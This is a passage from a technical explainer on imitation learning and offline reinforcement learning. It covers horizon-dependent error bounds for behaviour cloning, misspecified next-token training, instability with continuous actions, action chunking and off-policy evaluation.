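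The proof measures how far apart two policies are by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions P and Q over drives:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(o) − √Q(o))² = 2 − 2 Σ √(P(o)Q(o)), summed over all drives o

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if no drive is possible under both.

The first step of the proof shows that a high likelihood forces this distance to be small. Take a policy π in the class at squared distance D² from the expert. On one of the expert's recordings, the square root of the ratio P^π(o)/P^π⋆(o) has expected value Σ √(P^π(o)P^π⋆(o)), which is 1 − D²/2. The recordings are independent, so for all n together the expected value is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, this also bounds the probability that π fits the recordings at least as well as the expert's own policy does. If D² exceeds 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, that probability is below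 δ/|Π|, so the chance that any such distant policy fits so well is below δ. But the cloned policy π̂ always fits at least as well as the expert's, because the expert's policy is in the class and cloning picks the best fit. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

D²(P^π̂, P^π⋆) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

The second step turns distance into cost. Suppose the expert is deterministic, and let ρ be the probability that the learner's drive contains at least one action the expert would not have taken. Those drives have probability ρ under the learner and 0 under the expert, so they alone contribute ρ to the sum that defines D². Hence ρ ≤ D². The two drives are identical until the first disagreement, so ρ is also the probability of a disagreement on the expert's drive. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore costs nothing. If R is the largest possible total cost of a drive, the extra cost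 is at most Rρ, and so

J(π̂) − J(π⋆) ≤ R · D² ≤ 2R log(|Π|/δ)/n

(Foster and colleagues' version, 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n, has larger constants but gives the same rates.) This bound depends on the horizon only through R and the size of the class.

The older argument combined the bound ε ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n with the T²ε theorem. Each can be tight, but not both at once. If the policy errs at every step of one drive in n and nowhere else, ε is 1/n, but the extra cost is at most T/n because only that fraction of drives is affected. If errors instead occur at most once per drive and each ruins the rest of the drive, T²ε can be tight, but a fraction Tε of drives contain an error. If that fraction were much above 1/n, the n recordings would almost certainly reveal the mistake, and a policy that fit them exactly would avoid it. This analysis drops the older argument's premise that we know only the cloned policy's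 average error per step.

### Shared and separate parameters

How the extra cost grows now depends on the size of the policy class Π. Let Π₁ be the class of rules for a single step. A learner with a separate rule for each of T steps chooses from |Π₁|^T policies, so log |Π| = T log |Π₁|. The table gives the order of the extra cost for a deterministic expert.

| | Total cost at most 1 | Cost up to 1 per step (R = T) |
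|---|---|---|
| Parameters shared across steps | log \|Π\| / n | T · log \|Π\| / n |
| Separate parameters for each step | T · log \|Π₁\| / n | T² · log \|Π₁\| / n |

With ten states and three actions, log |Π| is about 11 if one rule applies throughout, and about 1,100 if there is a separate rule for each of 100 steps. This difference reconciles the new result with the tabular one. The tabular learner's penalty has one factor of T because costs add up over the drive and another because the learner has T times as much to learn. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation when the environment changes, describes the two results in the same way, tying the horizon-free rate to shared parameters and a controlled total cost. In practice, almost all imitation learners are single networks that act at every step, so the top row applies to them.

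With shared parameters, interaction can't improve the rate in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and a recovery cost of 1. Every method has an extra cost of order at least T/n on this task, even if it can query the expert and knows the transition rule. With separate parameters, a log-loss version of DAgger helps because its bound has u in place of R.

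Interaction can still help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In a two-step example from Foster and colleagues, the expert draws its first action from a very complicated distribution, but the second action is easy to learn and can make up for any first one. Cloning has to learn the complicated distribution, while DAgger can get the first action wrong, query the expert about the second, and match the expert's reward after a few episodes. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) builds on the idea. Its learner queries the expert in the states it reaches itself and estimates how valuable the expert's situation is after each action. The learner's model must then be able to represent those values, which is often easier than representing the expert's policy. As the learner's network got smaller, this combination did better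 than either interaction or value estimates alone.

### Where quadratic growth remains

The second step of the proof fails for an expert who acts at random, because two drives by the same expert would already disagree. The extra cost then depends on how much the expert's own random choices matter. Let σ² be the sum over all steps of the expected squared difference between the cost to be expected before the expert picks an action and the cost to be expected after it. Up to constants and a factor of log n, the extra cost is at most

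√(σ² log |Π| / n) + R log |Π| / n

If each step can cost up to 1, σ can be as large as T, and the number of recordings needed for a given extra cost grows with T² even when parameters are shared. Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in general, with or without interaction. Fewer recordings may be enough if no single action raises or lowers the expected total by more than ũ, because σ² is then at most ũ²T.

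Suppose log |Π| is 11, T is 100 and there are 10,000 recordings. Without constants and log n, the bound is 0.11 for a deterministic expert, 0.44 for a random expert with ũ = 1, and about 3.4 for a random expert in the worst case.

Imperfect training is another exception, though a less clear one. If the class contains only deterministic policies, including the expert's, any policy that makes no mistakes on the recordings achieves the horizon-free rate, whichever loss was used to train it. The losses differ when training stops short of the minimum. A 0-1 loss that is ε above the minimum can add RTε to the policy's regret relative to the expert, whereas a log loss that is ε above the minimum adds only about Rε. But part of this gap comes from how the losses are scaled, since Foster and colleagues average the 0-1 loss over steps and sum the log loss over the drive. A log loss that is 0.001 too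 high at each of 1,000 steps is 1 too high for the drive, which makes the bound useless. The log loss's more solid advantages are that it also suits stochastic experts and is far more practical to minimize.

Noise in the recorded actions can do much more damage. With noisy actions, the number of recordings that a natural form of log-loss cloning needs can grow exponentially with T, according to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026). The theorem also doesn't cover continuous actions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that neither the 0-1 loss nor the log loss works for such actions when the expert and environment are deterministic.

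### Testing the prediction

Foster and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon on Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and on BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. In both, the task stays the same however long it lasts. The experts were trained by reinforcement learning and always took their preferred action when their demonstrations were recorded. The learner started from random weights but had the same network design as the expert, so its policy class contained the expert's policy. Horizons ranged from 50 to 500 steps, and they rescaled the rewards so that the expert's total averaged 1 at every horizon.

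The gap between learner and expert shrank as the number of recordings grew and was largely independent of T. On this scale, quadratic growth would have widened the gap in proportion to T, or tenfold over the range. In BeamRider the gap shrank slightly at longer horizons, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples.

Performance did fall with length in two other tasks, a driving game on a grid, where the effect was mild, and a task in which a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to experts that become more complex as the task gets longer. A rough measure of complexity based on the size of the network's weights did rise with T, especially for the brackets. This fits the theory, but such an indirect measure can't establish the cause.

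The experiments also don't show that the log loss is responsible for the good results, since training with squared error did about as well on Walker2d. Walker2d also has continuous actions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The experiments are better evidence that cloning can be stable over long horizons than that this proof explains why. However, the Hellinger distance predicted rewards better than validation loss did over a Walker2d training run with squared error, in which some policies had nearly the same validation loss but quite different rewards.

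### When the class doesn't contain the expert

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies imitation learning under misspecification. Its main case is a model that generates a sequence of T tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time. In this case, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and log-loss cloning is ordinary next-token training.

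Let OPT be the smallest squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution of sequences and any model in the class. It is zero in the realizable case. Otherwise one would like a guarantee of the form

D² ≤ C · OPT + a term that vanishes as the data grow

with an approximation factor C that isn't too large. For next-token training, C can be of order T, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. It can also be infinite. If a model rules out a token that does occur, however rarely, its log loss is infinite and training will reject it, even if it is excellent otherwise.

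The loss in reward grows more slowly with T than the squared distance does. If the total reward is between 0 and 1, the loss is at most of order √(C · OPT), so a factor of T in squared distance becomes a factor of √T in reward. For example, if OPT is 0.0001 and T is 100, the best model loses at most about 0.01, and the trained one might lose 0.1.

The recordings contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a statistical method, the ρ-estimator, keeps C constant. It compares each model with every other model in the class by the likelihood ratio of whole sequences, and it passes that ratio through a function bounded between −1 and 1 so that a few badly predicted sequences can't outweigh the rest. But it has to find the model whose worst comparison is best, which is impractical for large classes.

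Methods that fit the model one position at a time can't achieve the same. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a task in which every such method has a C of order T, whatever loss it uses. (OPT is only 2^(−T) in that task, so T times OPT is still tiny. They acknowledge this as a weakness of the construction.)

They left open whether some other efficient method could achieve a smaller power of T. In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) settled this for linear autoregressive models with two possible tokens, where the log-odds of the next token are a linear function of known features, with the same d coefficients at every position. They give a polynomial-time method with a C of order d or √T, whichever is smaller. They also prove that no polynomial-time method that returns a model from the class can beat order √T for all d, under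 the standard assumption that fast randomized algorithms can't solve every problem in NP. Efficient methods that may return a model outside the class might still do better.

The square root comes from a compromise between giving less weight to sequences that have an unusually large effect on the coefficients and keeping some of the unweighted gradient, which the method needs to guide the search reliably. Suppose a fraction α of the probability belongs to sequences the best model can't explain, and the unweighted gradient keeps a weight η. The resulting errors are of order α/η and ηTα, which balance at η = 1/√T, where both are of order √T · α.

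### A rare context

An example from Jiang and colleagues shows how the log loss can fail. The model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1 and produces T tokens, each 0 or 1, in one of two contexts. The example uses the sigmoid function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

| | Probability of the context | True tokens | Model's probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common context | 1 − 1/T | Fair coin flips | s(θ/√T) |
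| Rare context | 1/T | Always 1 | s(θ) |

At θ = 0 the model is exactly right in the common context but performs badly in the rare one, where it gives every token probability one half. Since the rare context occurs once in T sequences and D² can't exceed 2, the total error is at most 2/T.

Raising θ to 1 lowers the log loss per token in the rare context from 0.69 to 0.31. This context occurs only once in T sequences, but it then contributes T tokens, so the average reduction per sequence is 0.38. In the common context, each token's loss rises by about 1/(8T), which adds up to 0.12 per sequence. The reduction outweighs the increase, and the log loss is lowest at θ = 1, so even infinite data would lead to this fit.

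| T | D² at θ = 0 | D² at θ = 1 (maximum likelihood) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.081 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.063 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.00020 | 0.062 | 309 |

The ratio grows in proportion to T because the best achievable error shrinks while the trained model's error hardly changes. The error itself grows if both contexts stay as they are for T = 1,000 and only the sequence length changes. Every token still has the same loss, so maximum likelihood still gives θ = 1. The trained model's squared distance from the truth is 0.008 for 100 tokens, 0.063 for 1,000 and 0.54 for 10,000, while for θ = 0 it never exceeds 0.002. In the common context, the trained model produces a 1 with probability 0.508 instead of 0.5. This difference is too small to notice in 100 tokens, but 10,000 tokens would contain about 5,080 ones instead of 5,000, and the standard deviation due to chance is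 only 50.

There is no covariate shift here. The two contexts are as frequent in use as in training, and the model ignores the tokens it has already produced, so its own output can't cause later errors. DAgger wouldn't help, because the correct distribution of the next token is the same after any earlier tokens, and labels on the model's own sequences would therefore lead to the same θ. The error arises because one parameter has to fit both contexts, and the log loss gives the rare one more influence than its frequency warrants when error is measured in Hellinger distance.

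Whether θ = 1 is a bad choice depends on the measure of error. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) proves that the approximation factor doesn't grow with T if error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between whole sequences. This is consistent with the example, where the rare context alone gives every θ a divergence of at least 0.31 from the truth, and the trained model, θ = 1, has the smallest divergence. Someone who wants sequences that look right 999 times in 1,000 would still prefer θ = 0.

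Error that grows with task length is therefore not enough to diagnose covariate shift. A better test is to compare the learner's error rate on the expert's states with its error rate on the states it reaches itself. For example, the driving model garage strayed from the human driver's path far more often from positions it had reached itself than from recorded ones, which suggests covariate shift. In the rare-context example, the two rates would be equal, and the remedy would be a richer model or a different loss.

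## Continuous actions and exponential growth of error

The guarantees for discrete actions, including the horizon-free one for log-loss cloning, hold only when the learner usually chooses exactly the expert's action. With real-valued actions such as steering angles, exact matches can be rare no matter how much data there is.

In a simple example from *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), a learner has to estimate an unknown function on [0, 1] whose slope never exceeds 1, and gets its exact values at n random points. The typical error can be as small as about 1/n, but in the worst case the estimate is almost never exactly right, so the 0-1 error is 100% for every n. The Hellinger distance has the same problem, because if two deterministic policies always differ even slightly in their first action, no trajectory is possible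 under both, and the squared distance takes its maximum value of 2.

Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again but causes a small error at every step. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves that the effect of these errors grows only polynomially with T if the dynamics are stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition. Without such conditions, the effect can grow exponentially.

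### Stability with and without a controller

Let s be the distance between a robot's hand and its intended path, and suppose that

sₜ₊₁ = m · sₜ + aₜ

where aₜ is a corrective action. If the robot makes no corrections, each step multiplies the deviation by m.

| | m = 0.9 | m = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A deviation of 1 mm, after 50 steps | 0.005 mm | 117 mm |
| The same deviation, after 100 steps | 0.00003 mm | 13.8 m |
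| A new error of 1 mm at every step, total after 100 steps | 10 mm | 138 m |

A system is open-loop stable if deviations die out when the actions are fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable under a given policy if they die out when that policy responds to the state. The policy aₜ = k · sₜ changes the multiplier from m to m + k. With k = −0.2, an expert turns an unstable 1.1 into a stable 0.9. A bad policy with k = 0.2 can destabilize a system that is open-loop stable, raising its multiplier from 0.9 to 1.1.

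For states with many dimensions, Simchowitz and colleagues compare two runs of the same system with different starting states and actions. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

‖sₜ₊₁ − s′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ ‖s₁ − s′₁‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−k) ‖aₖ − a′ₖ‖, with k running from 1 to t

If the learner's policy and the true system are stable together in this sense, the extra cost is at most the learner's total error on the expert's states times a constant that doesn't depend on T. But demonstrations show the system under the expert's control, where it may be stable even if it is unstable under the learner's.

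### Two systems that look the same

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this difficulty can make a learner's extra cost grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. They construct a family of tasks in which the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. A learner can achieve a small error on the expert's states, but for any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth deterministic policy, some task in the family has an extra cost of order at least 1.05ᵀ times that achievable error, up to a ceiling set by the policy's smoothness. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. Knowing the cost function doesn't help, and neither does adding random noise with the same distribution in every state.

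The proof relies on pairs of systems such as the following, where the state is (x, y) and the action is (a, b).

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + a | −0.9x + 0.6y + a |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + b | 0.2y + b |
| Expert's a | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
| Expert's b | 0.6x | 0 |

Both systems are stable without any control. In both, the expert brings x to 0 in one step and shrinks y to a fifth of its value. If the demonstrations start at x = 0, x stays at 0, and the recordings from the two systems are identical.

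A learner that matches these recordings must choose a = −0.6y when x = 0, but the data don't determine its response to x. Near zero, any smooth response is roughly a straight line, kx. The next x is then (1.4 + k)x in system A and (−0.9 + k)x in system B. These multipliers differ by 2.3, so whatever k is, at least one has a magnitude of 1.15 or more. At that rate, a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

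Taking no action would be safe in both systems, but the expert does act. In system A, a positive x pushes y below zero, and the term 0.6y then pulls x back down. The expert's action cancels this term. A learner that copies the cancellation removes this correction and may not replace it with the expert's own response to x.

The full construction also needs a source of small errors, because a learner could fit straight-line experts exactly. Some demonstrations therefore start in another region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. The resulting error moves x slightly away from 0.

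Either expert would correct this deviation in one step, so the task resembles the road through a field, where the expert could recover easily but the clone couldn't. A learner that knew the transition rule could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the true system stable.

### Policies that escape the bound

The lower bound applies to smooth policies that depend only on the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues show what happens without these restrictions in a one-dimensional example, in which the next x is either 1.1x + a or −1.1x + a and the learner doesn't know which. Any smooth deterministic policy makes deviations grow for one of the two signs, but several stranger policies work:

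- A policy can alternate between a = −1.1x and a = 1.1x. One of the two cancels the deviation exactly, so x reaches 0 within two steps.
- A policy with a memory can work out the sign from the previous step and then cancel the deviation.
- A policy can toss a coin at each step to choose between the same two actions. Half the time this cancels the deviation for good, and otherwise it multiplies it by 2.2. If we count no deviation as larger than 1, the average deviation from a start of 0.001 never exceeds about 0.002.
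- A deterministic policy can switch between the two responses in ever narrower bands around zero. A growing deviation soon lands in a band with the right response.

Tossing a coin only partly avoids the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of random policies with smooth averages, a version of the cost that gives more weight to rare large failures still grows exponentially until it reaches a certain level. That level falls more slowly than the training error as data accumulate.

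Better demonstrations can also prevent exponential growth of error. If the expert's states are spread smoothly enough in every direction, the error of plain cloning with a smooth policy grows only linearly in T. This holds even if the system is unstable on its own, as long as the expert stabilizes it.

Without such demonstrations, instability makes the problem much worse. The lower bound becomes 2ᵀ times the achievable training error, again up to a ceiling, and it holds for every policy, including random, non-smooth and history-dependent ones. (The state needs a number of dimensions that grows with log T. In one dimension, the tricks above still work.)

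Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their stable construction. With plain cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error when running the policy rose. Taking random actions or no actions caused larger errors at first, but these didn't accumulate, and in the long run both did better than the learned policies. Diffusion Policy, which generates an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, did better than plain cloning, and it improved further when four or eight of its predicted actions were executed at a time.

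They suggest that diffusion policies may help because their randomness depends on the state, as in the coin toss. Later evidence makes this doubtful for ordinary robot tasks. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2025) compared flow models, close relatives of diffusion models, with the same networks trained by plain regression. Across 28 benchmarks, the flow models had a clear advantage on only a handful of tasks, which required high precision. On one of these, hanging a tool on a frame, a flow policy succeeded 80% of the time with random starting noise and 78% with the noise set to zero. A two-step policy trained with noise but run deterministically nearly matched the flow models. Pan and colleagues credit the combination of computing an action in stages and adding noise during training, which kept actions plausible in unfamiliar states.

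### Executing several actions before looking again

In action chunking, a policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes several of them before using a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that action chunking keeps error from growing exponentially if the system is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough.

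For example, suppose the true system is A of the two systems above, but the learner has ended up with expert B's policy and plans its actions with a model of system B. This learner fits the demonstrations perfectly. If x is off by d and the learner replans at every step, the deviation is multiplied by 2.3 each time.

With chunks, the learner plans one correction, a = 0.9d, and then no further action, because this would bring x back to 0 in system B. In system A the correction is wrong, and x jumps to 2.3d. It rises to about 3.1d over the next few steps, then falls to 0.38d after 20 steps because system A is stable on its own. The next chunk repeats the mistake from this smaller deviation. With chunks of 15 steps or more, the deviation shrinks from one chunk to the next, whereas with chunks of five steps it would triple each time.

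The general guarantee requires the learner's policy to be stable under the model it plans with, but the model doesn't have to be accurate. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with constants that describe the system's stability and the policy's steepness. With chunks longer than that, the total squared deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task is. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that predicts a long sequence but executes only its first action.

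The paper tested this on the tool-hanging task, with a deterministic expert that responded only to the current state and a learner that could observe the full state. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while the length of the predicted sequence had much less effect. The robot arm was effectively stable, because the policy only chose positions for the hand and a separate fast controller moved the hand there.

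Chunking prevents the policy from reacting until the chunk ends. If an object slips just after a chunk begins, the robot carries on with the old plan. In an unstable system, deviations also grow during the chunk. Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without a stabilizing controller of this kind.

### Noise in the demonstrations

For such systems, the same paper changes the data instead. Like DART, it adds random noise to the expert's actions but records the actions the expert intended. In the two-system example, this noise would move x away from 0, and the expert's response, −1.4x or 0.9x, would show which system the expert was controlling.

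A learner's errors and the noise both enter the system through actions. Noise of equal size in every action direction therefore produces the largest deviations in the directions that the system amplifies most, which is where the learner most needs examples. The noise doesn't need to reach every possible state.

When half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the total squared deviation is at most of order T/σ² times the training error, where σ is the size of the noise. This bound holds if the expert stabilizes the system and the dynamics and policies are smooth. With only noisy demonstrations, the robot's path can drift away from the expert's usual path, which leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

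On HalfCheetah, one round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger and DART, which adjust their data collection to the learner's errors. Increasing the noise helped up to a limit when the labels were clean, but recording the noisy actions as labels was catastrophic when the noise was large. These results conflict with the DART experiments, in which equal noise in all directions worked badly. The size of the noise may explain part of the difference.

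### Chunking in current robots

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) reports that nearly every large robot policy since the 2023 method ACT executes actions in chunks. It is less clear that stability is the main reason why they do so.

One experiment tested policies that choose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. These policies make as many decisions as ordinary ones, so a shorter effective horizon can't explain any benefit. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies trained on human demonstrations in simulation.

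| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 manipulation tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Using an older observation can help because the robot had drifted less when the observation was made. For a class of smooth systems, Lazzati and colleagues prove that worst-case error can grow as 2ᵀ when the policy uses current observations, and that either executing actions in chunks of k steps or delaying observations by k steps reduces this to (k + 1)^(T/k). With T = 100 and k = 10, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁰, which is still far too large to predict how well a real robot will perform.

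Old observations also help a policy imitate human habits. People opening a drawer often pause after grasping the handle. The current image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, so a policy without memory may wait too long or move too soon. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage of chunks over a fixed delay to an effect like averaging several models, because a chunking network learns to predict each action from many earlier observations. At 50 to 60 actions a second, a fixed delay no longer performed as well as chunks.

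In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) attribute the benefit of executing actions in chunks mainly to the expert's memory. They tested policies that received only the last two images on four simulated tasks. Policies that learned from people did best with fairly long chunks, while policies that learned from automated experts that needed no more than those two images did best executing one action at a time.

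Accumulating error mattered mainly when data were scarce. In a furniture assembly task with 100 demonstrations from an expert without memory, the best policy executed actions in chunks of four, but with 200 or more demonstrations the advantage largely disappeared. Three rounds of expert corrections changed the best chunk length very little. These results seem to conflict with the tool-hanging result, where chunks helped even though the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the learner there had too little data, or that discarding the expert's failed attempts made the remaining demonstrations depend on history.

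The assumption that a system damps every deviation at a steady rate also looks too simple. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* found few states that clearly damped errors, and it found that the growth of an error depends heavily on the period measured. In a lifting task, a small error in one action grew fast enough to double within the first eight steps from 70% of states. Over 24 steps, growth was fast enough to double the error from only 21% of states, because most of the growth came early. A short chunk may therefore end while the error is still growing.

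Longer memory could make long chunks unnecessary. In the furniture task, the policies learned from 1,000 demonstrations by an automated expert that had a memory. Policies that received 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, while the best policy with two images executed six at a time and reached 90.6%. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. Increasing the memory from two images to eight raised the success rate and reduced the best chunk length from eight actions to two, although they ran only 20 trials per setting.

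## Reinforcement learning from recorded data and learned models

Recorded data for reinforcement learning usually come from a policy other than the learner's own, called the behaviour policy π₀. The data contain the states and actions of π₀, but the learner needs information about those of its own policy π. If the input is the state and action, and the output is the reward and next state, this is covariate shift in the strict sense, because the environment responds to an action in a given state the same way under either policy.

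### Judging a new policy from old logs

A hospital may want to know how well a new treatment policy would work before trying it on patients. Estimating this from old records is called off-policy evaluation, and importance weighting works here much as it does for one-step prediction. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the weight of a recorded trajectory is

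w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)] · … · [π(a_T | s_T) / π₀(a_T | s_T)]

Averaging w times the total reward gives an unbiased estimate of the value of π, as long as π₀ has some chance of taking every action that π might take.

Multiplying the probability ratios across steps can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the logged policy chose between two actions by tossing a fair coin at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. A recorded trajectory has nonzero weight only if all 20 actions match, which happens on average once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 trajectories. A log of 10,000 trajectories has about a 1% chance of containing a match. If it contains none, the estimate is zero however good the new policy is, and if it contains one, the estimate is about 100 times too high.

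Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a single-state task of this kind to show that the problem comes from the method, not the data. The 10,000 trajectories contain 200,000 steps, and about half of these show what happens after the first action. In general, if no single ratio exceeds C, the error of the weighted estimate is of order √(Cᵀ/n) times the largest possible total reward. With C = 1.05 and T = 20, Cᵀ is only 2.7, so the method works for policies very close to the logged one. Some recent research, including *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026), keeps the variance down by evaluating only small changes to the current policy.

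The table compares several better estimators on the coin-toss logs. We assume a single state and a reward of exactly 1 whenever the policy takes the first action, so the new policy's true value is 20.

| Method | Trajectories needed for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|
| One weight for the whole trajectory | 419 million |
| Per-decision weights | 6.3 million |
| Doubly robust, with predicted rewards 10% too low | 63,000 |
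| State-distribution weights | 20 |

A reward can't depend on later actions, so per-decision weighting multiplies the reward at step t only by the ratios up to step t. Early rewards therefore get moderate weights, but the last reward still needs all 20 ratios. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that per-decision weighting can have a higher variance than whole-trajectory weighting. For example, suppose the rewards in a two-step task are always 1 and then −1. Every total is zero, so whole-trajectory weighting always gives the exact value. Per-decision weighting multiplies the two rewards by different random numbers, so they no longer cancel.

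The doubly robust estimator again starts with predictions, this time of the value of each state and action, and uses weighted data only to correct their errors. In the example, those errors are a tenth as large as the rewards, so the variance falls by a factor of 100. The variance still grows exponentially with T unless the predictions are exact.

State-distribution weighting gets rid of the product. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, weight each recorded reward by

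[d_π(s) / d_π₀(s)] · [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

where d_π and d_π₀ are the state distributions of the two policies. Their example is a ring of states on which the old policy mostly moves clockwise and the new one mostly moves counterclockwise. Say each moves in its preferred direction 80% of the time. In the long run both spend equal time in every state, so the first ratio is 1 and the weights are 4 or 1/4. The mean squared weight is 3.25 for any horizon. For whole trajectories of 20 steps, it would be 3.25²⁰, or about 17 billion.

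The ratio of the state distributions is usually unknown because it depends on the transition rule. But with the right ratio, the weighted flow into each state must match the weight of the state itself. Liu, Tang and colleagues look for weights that satisfy this condition for a large set of test functions.

All this assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this assumption can reduce the best achievable dependence on the horizon from exponential to polynomial, but only if it is scientifically credible. It fails if a hospital's records leave out something that affects patients' later health, such as age in the example of the two hospitals. The main advantage of whole-trajectory weighting is that it does not need this assumption.

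### Learning a better policy from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a good policy from recorded data alone. Many of its methods estimate Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, the best-known method, fits Q(s, a) to the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

where r is the recorded reward, s′ the recorded next state and γ the discount factor. Nothing requires the best-looking a′ to be an action that anybody took in s′.

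Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 1, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest estimate will be about 1.77 on average, so the target is 0.77γ too high. Errors are largest for actions that the data don't cover, so those actions tend to have the largest estimates. The next update passes the overestimate back to earlier states. If every update added the same bias b, the total bias would approach b/(1 − γ), or 100b for γ = 0.99.

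Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). They tested how much it matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, without letting it act, on three kinds of data: a million varied steps from another agent's entire training run, demonstrations by a trained agent, and the experience of a second DDPG agent learning at the same time.

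The last comparison is the cleanest because both agents used the same algorithm and data, but only one chose the actions. The agent that only watched did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other agent's stayed stable. When the data came from expert demonstrations, the learner overestimated the value of actions the expert never took, so it soon switched to them. As with the shoulder of the toy road, reweighting the data wouldn't have helped.

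Fujimoto and colleagues addressed this problem by allowing only actions similar to those in the data. A generative model generates likely actions for each state, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the learner picks the one with the highest estimated value.

Value estimates can diverge even without a maximum, just because the data contain states in the wrong proportions. Suppose there are two states with no rewards. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. The model gives them values θ and 2θ, so it is correct at θ = 0. Each round of fitting chooses a new θ′ that brings θ′ and 2θ′ as close as possible to the target 2γθ, which is the same for both states. With γ = 0.9 and equal amounts of data from the two states, θ′ = 1.08θ, so any error grows without bound. Under discounting, a policy that starts in state 1 spends 10% of its time there and 90% in state 2.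 With data in those proportions, θ′ = 0.92θ and the error shrinks to zero. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of this kind, by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in which fitting diverges despite infinite data, exact optimization and a realizable model with one parameter.

### Coverage conditions and pessimism

The usual measure of coverage in this field is the concentrability coefficient, C_π, which is the largest ratio of how often π visits a state-action pair to how often the pair occurs in the data. In the coin-toss example it is 2, whereas the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,048,576. Jiang and Xie show that with enough coverage and a suitable class F of value functions, the error in the estimated value of π is of order

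[V_max / (1 − γ)] · √(C_π log(|F|/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where V_max is the largest possible total reward. Nothing here grows exponentially with the horizon as long as C_π doesn't.

Choosing the best policy is harder than evaluating one. If the learner simply takes the policy with the highest estimated value, it needs a reliable estimate for every policy it might choose, so the data must cover them all. This all-policy coverage may be impossible. In a task where each sequence of actions leads to a different place, two actions and 20 steps give over a million paths, which cannot all be common in any dataset.

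A pessimistic learner needs less coverage because it judges each option by the low end of its estimated range. Suppose 10,000 recorded uses of treatment A had an average benefit of 0.6, and four uses of treatment B had an average of 0.8. If the margin of error is about 1/√n, the low ends are 0.59 and 0.3, so the learner chooses A. It may miss a better treatment, but compared with any alternative, it loses at most the amount by which it underestimated that alternative. This amount is small for policies that the data cover well, so the learner does nearly as well as the best of them. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy, a condition called single-policy coverage.

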